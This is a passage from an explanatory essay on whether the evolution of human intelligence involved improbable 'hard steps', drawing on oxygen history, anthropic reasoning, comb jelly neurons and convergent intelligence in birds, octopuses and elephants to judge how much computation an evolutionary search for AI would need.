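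Erdil's formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose instead that nine of the ten steps each have a one-in-ten chance of happening in the time available, and the tenth has a chance of one in 10^11. The overall chance is still about 10^-20, but a run 100 times as long would complete the nine and almost certainly fail at the tenth. The correction would then be 11 orders of magnitude instead of two. We could not tell the two cases apart from the dates, because on successful planets the timing of a hard step barely depends on how hard it is. Even with ten equal steps, the power law becomes inaccurate before success is likely. A run 100 times as long succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time, and even odds require one about 270 times as long.

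The correction also affects a late start differently from an early one. Suppose that six equally hard steps together give p = 10^-20 and that the last was the change from ape to human. Each step then takes an average of about 2,000 times the 5 billion years available, or 10^13 years. An engineer who starts with an ape has to wait that long, even though our ancestors took only 7 million years. Hominins performed about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the expected cost is

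3 × 10^20 seconds × 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s ≈ 4 × 10^40 FLOP

That is more than a million times the recorded hominin total. Running all of the world's nervous systems for the same wait would take about 3 × 10^45 FLOP, between 10,000 and 20,000 times the recorded total since the first neurons. Choosing the shorter span no longer reduces the computation, because the wait for the last step accounts for most of both figures. The figures still differ because one counts fewer animals.

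Extra time helps only with steps that evolution can attempt again. Shulman and Bostrom describe a planet where nervous systems evolve quickly but usually have a design that can't develop into a human-like brain. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and keeps out the others. Most such planets never produce human-like intelligence, and the few that do have an ordinary-looking history, so we can't detect this kind of luck from timing. A longer run can't fix a bad design, so the engineer has to start again, and the correction returns to 1/p unless people can recognise the bad design and replace it.

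### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues proposed in *Science Advances* in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. They challenge Carter's claim that there was no good reason for our arrival to have been delayed, replying that geologists can think of several.

Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none for about the first half of the Earth's history, and the level became stable near today's only 400 to 420 million years ago. Researchers have estimated from the altitude of the highest settlements that people need 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently. The Earth could therefore have reliably supported people for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen than people, but they too probably could not have lived before 2.2 billion years ago.

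On this view, intelligence arrived late because the planet was slow to develop the conditions for it. Each biological step followed reasonably soon after it became possible.

Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. A new form of life can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, as photosynthetic bacteria did when they added oxygen to the air. To show how extinction could hide repeated steps, they cite *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. The ancestors of plants had done much the same more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and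 if a similar group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had existed.

Mills and colleagues point to evidence in favour of Carter's model and don't claim to have disproved it. The five hard steps other researchers propose most often are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

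This evidence is weaker than it seems. If five dates fall at random, the longest of the four gaps between them is more than three times the shortest 90 per cent of the time, and more than twice the shortest 97 per cent of the time. The proposed steps are more evenly spaced than the model would usually produce, perhaps because people tend to list milestones that are well separated.

The oxygen argument has a useful consequence for the later starting dates. Suppose that k hard steps each needed roughly modern oxygen levels. The period in which they could happen opened 400 million years ago and will last for perhaps another billion years. The chance that all k would be finished by now is

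(0.4 / 1.4)^k

That is 29 per cent for one step, 8 per cent for two and 2 per cent for three. If Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, probably at most one of the changes that needed this much oxygen was a hard step. This applies to much of vertebrate history and all of primate history, but not to the first nervous systems, which may have needed much less oxygen.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation in 2021. They assumed that intelligence could evolve only after land vertebrates, and that land vertebrates could evolve only once there was enough oxygen, which they dated to 800 million years ago. These assumptions made quick steps much more plausible, but over 60 per cent of the probability still went to chances below one in 10^12. As before, that figure depends heavily on how long they allowed the waits to be. They also argued that any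 alternative must explain why both complex cells and intelligence took so long. Mills and colleagues offer an answer for complex cells, but their evidence for what delayed photosynthesis is much less certain.

The rise of oxygen may also have been unlikely. Mills and colleagues accept that if it was, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones. This would matter a great deal to anyone looking for life on other planets. It would have very little effect on how much computation a computer search needs, because an engineer doesn't have to wait for the air to become breathable.

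A more direct disagreement comes from Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, who discuss the challenge by Mills and colleagues and argue for two hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. Both, they say, need a code and something that can interpret it, and neither is of much use without the other. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery that it can build only by reading its genes. If C is the code and I its interpreter, each has to produce the other:

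I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Evolution has to reach a stable pair of this kind, and Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the paths leading to one are narrow and easy to stray from. Carter similarly named the genetic code and a late change in the brain as candidate hard steps. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right about language, even a count limited to hominin evolution includes a hard step. But they present this as a conjecture, and showing that a problem is circular doesn't establish how long evolution would take to solve it. Language could also have grown from simpler signals that were already useful, with speakers and listeners improving together.

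The challenge has begun to influence research on how civilisations might spread through space. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends using only three parameters in its model by noting that a more complicated 2021 model relied on an evolutionary assumption that Mills and colleagues had since criticised.

Observations may eventually help settle the matter. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas a hard step at the origin of life or photosynthesis would make them rare. Finding many such atmospheres would support their account of the early steps but reveal little about anything after the first neurons, since an oxygen-rich planet can have no animals.

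### Reasoning from our own existence

Carter's argument treats our existence as no evidence about how common intelligence is. Philosophers disagree about whether that is correct, and Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare the two leading rules for this kind of reasoning. In it, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

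Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent of people are after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and looking then brings the odds back to even.

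Applied to evolution, the self-sampling assumption supports Carter's approach. Intelligent beings will find that they evolved however hard it was, so evidence of the difficulty has to come from the timing of evolution and from abilities that evolved more than once. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more people in our position. It does not favour the very easiest cases, because most civilisations would then appear much earlier in their planet's life than ours did. Under this assumption, the correction for luck would be at most modest.

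The second rule also has strange consequences. Under it, if you give any probability to a universe containing infinitely many people like us, you must become certain that you live in one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the rule would also support almost any bizarre theory that implied enough observers. Erdil also rejects the rule, which is why he needed a correction for luck.

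## Which steps evolution took more than once

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we should not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. That reasoning fails for human intelligence, because every step on the way to humans had to happen at least once, however unlikely it was, or nobody would be here to study it. The reasoning does work for any step that evolution also took on another branch of the tree of life, because our existence did not guarantee that the step would be repeated.

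Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example for the sonar case. Suppose we at first consider two theories equally likely, one on which 1 per cent of planets with observers have sonar and one on which all of them do. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first.

Failing to find a repeat is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an easy step has an even chance of happening again on another branch, and a hard step has a one-in-a-million chance. A second occurrence shifts the odds towards "easy" by a factor of 500,000. The lack of one shifts them towards "hard" by a factor of only about two, because half of easy steps would also have happened just once.

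When two lineages evolve the same trait independently, only the steps after they separated were repeated. Whatever they inherited from their last common ancestor may have evolved only once.

### Whether neurons evolved twice

The best candidates for a second origin of neurons are comb jellies, transparent marine predators that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have nerves and muscles, which sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat, very simple animals) lack. The remaining animals are the cnidarians, such as jellyfish and corals, and the bilaterians, which include worms, insects and vertebrates. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, cnidarians and bilaterians almost certainly inherited their neurons from a shared ancestor, but it is unclear whether comb jellies did.

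Part of the argument is about which group branched off first from all other animals. The table shows how many changes each answer requires, assuming that placozoans branched off after both sponges and comb jellies.

| First branch | If neurons evolved once | If neurons evolved twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sponges | one gain, one loss (placozoans) | two gains |
| Comb jellies | one gain, two losses (sponges and placozoans) | two gains |

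If comb jellies branched off before sponges, a single origin of neurons requires one more loss than if sponges branched off first. That slightly favours two origins, but neurons are probably much easier to lose than to evolve, so the branching order can't settle whether they evolved once or twice. *Alternative neural systems* argues for separate origins whichever group branched off first.

Biologists thought sponges were the first branch of the animal tree until 2008, when Casey Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes in 77 species and found that comb jellies branched off first. Dozens of studies have since supported one or the other. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains that the question is difficult because the first two branches may have separated less than five million years apart, which left little time for telltale genetic changes, and because some 600 million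 years of later changes have obscured them.

In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues used a different kind of evidence, the arrangement of genes on chromosomes. Some groups of genes are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in single-celled relatives of animals, but on the same chromosome in sponges, jellyfish and bilaterians. Once two chromosomes have fused and their genes have mixed, the genes are very unlikely to separate into their original groups again. The fusions therefore seem to have happened after comb jellies branched off. In a statement from UC Santa Cruz (2023), Schultz called this the strongest evidence yet.

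Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, disputed the statistics used by Schultz's team. The team had shuffled the genes of every species independently to find out how often such groups would arise by chance. But related animals already have similar gene arrangements, so this method counts partly repeated evidence as independent. Copley showed that adding an exact copy of one species makes a match look more significant, although it adds no information.

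Some of the links hold up well under his stricter test. In one case, 15 of 27 genes shared by a set of animal chromosomes are on a single chromosome of the single-celled *Capsaspora*, where two or three would be expected by chance. But only two of the proposed fusions hold up when compared with *Capsaspora*, and three when compared with another single-celled relative. This weakens the case for comb jellies but doesn't establish a case for sponges.

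*Science* published the latest major study favoring sponges, by Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King, in November 2025 and retracted it at their request in February 2026. *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026) lists two errors. The data included unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores, and the software did not properly handle trees in which some branching points had been merged. Dunn, who found the errors with colleagues, says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

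Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, still consider the debate "far from closed", partly because each new dataset has been able to support either answer. Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (2026) puts the comb jellies' split from other animals at around 700 million years ago. If that is right and neurons evolved only once, before the split, the longest span in the cost estimates should be about a sixth longer, which is negligible.

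### What comb-jelly nerves look like

*Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence from the nerves themselves. The team used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*. All five nerve-net neurons they traced were fused into one continuous network within a single membrane. The team found no synapses between these neurons, although the net does form synapses with other kinds of cell.

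Newer work has found more unusual anatomy. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* mapped about 900 cells in the animal's gravity-sensing organ and found another type of fused neuron. A separate 2026 study of the same organ identified 17 cell types, 11 of them new, according to ScienceAlert's *The comb jelly brain is far more complex than we ever realized*. The University of Bergen, where the lead researcher works, presents the study as new support for the idea that nervous systems evolved more than once.

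But a strange design could also be an old one that has changed a lot. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a nerve net in *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, in which 20 neurons touch one another through interlocking projections and have no ordinary synapses. *Hydra* belongs to the cnidarians, whose neurons almost certainly share an origin with ours. A nerve net can evidently lose synapses without evolving again from scratch. Even *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, which favours separate origins, describes the fused nets as more likely a later specialisation.

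The genetic evidence has similar weaknesses. The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz and colleagues found that the comb jelly *Pleurobrachia* seems to lack serotonin, acetylcholine and several genes typical of neurons in other animals. But according to *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, some of those genes exist only in bilaterians, so their absence from comb jellies is no surprise. Other comb jellies may use some of the chemicals that *Pleurobrachia* seems to lack. *Mnemiopsis*, for instance, has a gene for an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine.

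A second origin of neurons is plausible, and the case for it is better than it was in 2012, when Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems had evolved only once. *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* notes that ion channels and synaptic proteins, the main working parts of a neuron, are older than neurons, so a second origin would be only a partial repeat, using much the same parts as the first. It would show that putting the parts together wasn't very hard, but not how hard the parts were to evolve. A count that starts with the first neurons leaves out the evolution of the parts anyway.

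### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Complex brains are much clearer examples. The three animals below split from the human line at different points, so each tests a different stretch of evolution.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor already had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | at least 560 million years ago | a wormlike body and a very simple nervous system |
| Crow | about 300 million years ago | a vertebrate brain, probably without a layered cortex |
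| Elephant | about 100 million years ago | a small mammal's brain with a layered cortex |

The octopus lineage had the furthest to go to evolve intelligence, because its last common ancestor with humans was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. In a 1992 experiment, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let untrained octopuses watch a trained one choose between a red ball and a white ball. When tested alone, the watchers consistently picked the ball they had seen it choose, and they learned faster than the trained animals had. This is surprising because octopuses mostly live alone and have little chance to learn from one another in the wild.

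In the best-known test of a crow, a New Caledonian crow named Betty had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Without any training, she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. In further trials, she succeeded nine times out of ten. Researchers later saw wild-caught crows of the same species bending twigs into hooks, so Betty may have adapted a habit of her species rather than inventing the solution. Still, she applied it to an unfamiliar material and a new problem.

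Ravens seem to keep track of what others can see. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues let ravens hide food while hearing another raven behind a wall. The birds guarded their food as though watched when a peephole in the wall was open, but not when it was closed. Bugnyar attributes such abilities to competition over hidden food, and describes the similarities with primates only as "hints" of convergent evolution.

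In 2006 researchers tested whether three Asian elephants could recognize themselves, by painting a mark on each one's head where it could see the mark only in a mirror. One elephant, Happy, passed by touching the mark repeatedly, but the other two did not. A small fish, the cleaner wrasse, has since passed a version of the test, so the mirror result isn't strong evidence of an ape-like mind. Shulman and Bostrom cite better evidence, a review that also considered elephants' tool use, sense of number and empathy, and judged them comparable to the great apes.

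These tests show that good memory, flexible learning and tool use evolved more than once, starting from very simple nervous systems. They don't measure a single quantity called intelligence, and a species can do well on one test and badly on another.

### How birds built their brains

Birds are the best case for studying how such abilities evolved, because their brains are small but densely packed with neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 species by dissolving brain tissue, the method Herculano-Houzel had used for primates. A raven's brain weighs 14 g but has about 2.2 billion neurons, about 1.2 billion of them in the pallium, which in mammals includes the cortex. A capuchin monkey has roughly as many neurons in its cortex as a raven has in its pallium, but its brain weighs over 50 g. The blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium,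 slightly more than a macaque has in its cortex, though its brain weighs less than a quarter as much as the macaque's.

Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 suggest that birds and mammals evolved much of their brain circuitry separately, rather than birds inheriting the basic circuits from their shared ancestor and only adding neurons. In one of them, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar work in the adult animals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain, as one would expect if the circuits had evolved separately.

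Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in the pallium of chickens, mice and reptiles. Most of the inhibitory neurons, which damp down the activity of other cells, had clear counterparts across the groups. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged much more, except in the region around the hippocampus. So birds and mammals evolved different forebrains from some of the same components.

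The similar results matter more than the different routes for estimating how much search evolution needed. Evolution produced a forebrain with more than a billion neurons, and the accompanying flexible behaviour, at least twice in the last 300 million years, so a layered mammalian cortex can't be the only way to produce them.

### Why only one species reached the human level

Humans are the only living species with a language that has open-ended grammar or a technology that improves over many generations. Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the cleverness of other animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. The last stage, from a chimpanzee or a crow to a human, may be a hard step. Or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design, without which none of its descendants could have become clever.

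Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an easy last stage could still have happened only once because the first species to complete it prevents others from following. Humans have driven many species extinct, may have helped eliminate the other hominins, and are now the dominant tool users. This explanation works only if the typical intelligent species can make technology. Most clever animals have some way to handle objects, although whales and dolphins may be exceptions.

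A rough calculation suggests that our being alone would be unsurprising even without this effect. Suppose that five lineages of clever animals have each existed for 20 million years, or 100 million years in total. If a lineage takes w million years on average to reach the human level, the chance that none of them does so in that time is

e^(−100/w)

This falls below 5 per cent when w is less than about 33, so the last stage probably takes longer than 33 million years on average. Modern humans appeared only 300,000 years ago, which has left very little time for a second species to catch up. Even if the average were 33 million years, the chance that any of the other four lineages would reach the human level in that time is only about 4 per cent.

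Because of the observation selection effect, the same calculation sets no upper limit on w.

It also assumes that all five lineages could have taken the last step, which is doubtful. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they can't pass on what they learn. Dolphins have no hands and can't use fire. Elephants are harder to rule out, since they live for decades in close groups and have a trunk that can pick up a single leaf. If even elephants lacked something essential, the wait for the last step probably began only with the apes, which makes it more likely that the step was easy.

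The last part of the increase in brain size from ape to human may have happened twice, once in our line and once in Neanderthals. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, controlled fire and made complex tools. Their line separated from ours only about 600,000 years ago, and both lines seem to have evolved larger brains separately after that. But the common ancestor already had a brain more than twice the size of an ape's. Most of the change from ape to human had therefore happened before the split, so Neanderthals can't show that evolution repeated it.

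Neanderthals also provide limited evidence about language, because nobody knows how well they spoke. If they did speak, they may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor with modern humans. Genes could also have passed between the two groups when they interbred. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread through Europe, which fits the idea that one intelligent species displaces others. But the cause is still disputed, and the two populations had coexisted for hundreds of thousands of years while living mostly apart.

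### Luck that repeats can hide

A trait can seem easy to evolve because the lineages that evolved it all inherited a lucky feature from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom give eyes as an example. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, which suggests that eyes evolved many times. But all of these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and a control gene called *PAX6*, both inherited from a common ancestor. If opsins had been extremely unlikely to evolve, we could not tell by counting the different kinds of eye. Similarly, some obscure feature of early neurons could have made brains easier to evolve later.

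A lucky feature that helped both octopuses and humans evolve intelligence must be at least 560 million years old. It therefore arose before the first vertebrates, and no later than about 40 million years after neurons appeared. A feature that helped only birds and mammals could be as recent as 300 million years old, but then octopuses must have evolved intelligence without it.

Luck in the environment could also have helped every lineage at once. The asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs may have made room for clever birds as well as clever mammals, in which case ravens and elephants would not be independent evidence that clever animals usually evolve. As with oxygen, though, this kind of luck hardly affects how much computation a computer search needs, because the engineer chooses the environment.

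Shulman and Bostrom's other caveat is that some designs can't be extended. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by making it bigger. Octopus or crow brains might similarly be good at what they do but impossible to extend. In that case, we could learn little from their evolution about how hard it was to find a brain that can be extended, like that of early primates.

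The bird neuron counts partly address this worry. A design that fits as many neurons into 14 g as some monkeys have in over 50 g does not look like a poor basis for a larger brain. The need to stay light enough to fly can't fully explain why no bird has one, because ostriches and emus lost the ability to fly and still have small brains for their size. Octopus brains are harder to judge, because more than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms and we don't know whether a much larger version of that arrangement would work.

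### What this means for each start

| Stretch of the human line | Did it happen elsewhere? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of neurons | possibly | comb jellies |
| Very simple nervous system to complex brain | yes | octopuses |
| Early land vertebrate to large, densely packed forebrain | yes | crows and parrots |
| Early mammal to ape-like abilities | probably | elephants |
| Ape to human | not independently | Neanderthals share most of this stretch |

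If the search is counted from the first neurons, it includes the steps with the best evidence that evolution took them more than once. Unless an early step depended on luck we haven't detected, evolution could probably get from a simple nervous system to an animal about as intelligent as a crow on many planets like ours, so that part of the estimate needs little correction for luck. The last part, from that level of intelligence to a human's, might still need a large correction.

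Starting with the first vertebrates excludes the earlier period in which the common ancestors of vertebrates and octopuses may have been lucky. But the engineer then has to supply whatever that luck produced. The octopus offers some reassurance, since it shows that a complex brain can evolve without a vertebrate ancestor.

If the search is counted from the first primates, crows and elephants suggest that evolution could reach roughly an ape's abilities more than once, because both came a long way toward them without primate ancestors. They don't show that it was easy for evolution to find the particular kind of brain primates have, which could evolve into a human one.

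Other animals provide almost no support for counting from the first hominins, because that count covers only the stretch that no separate lineage has repeated. The gradual growth of the hominin brain is still the best evidence that this stretch was easy.
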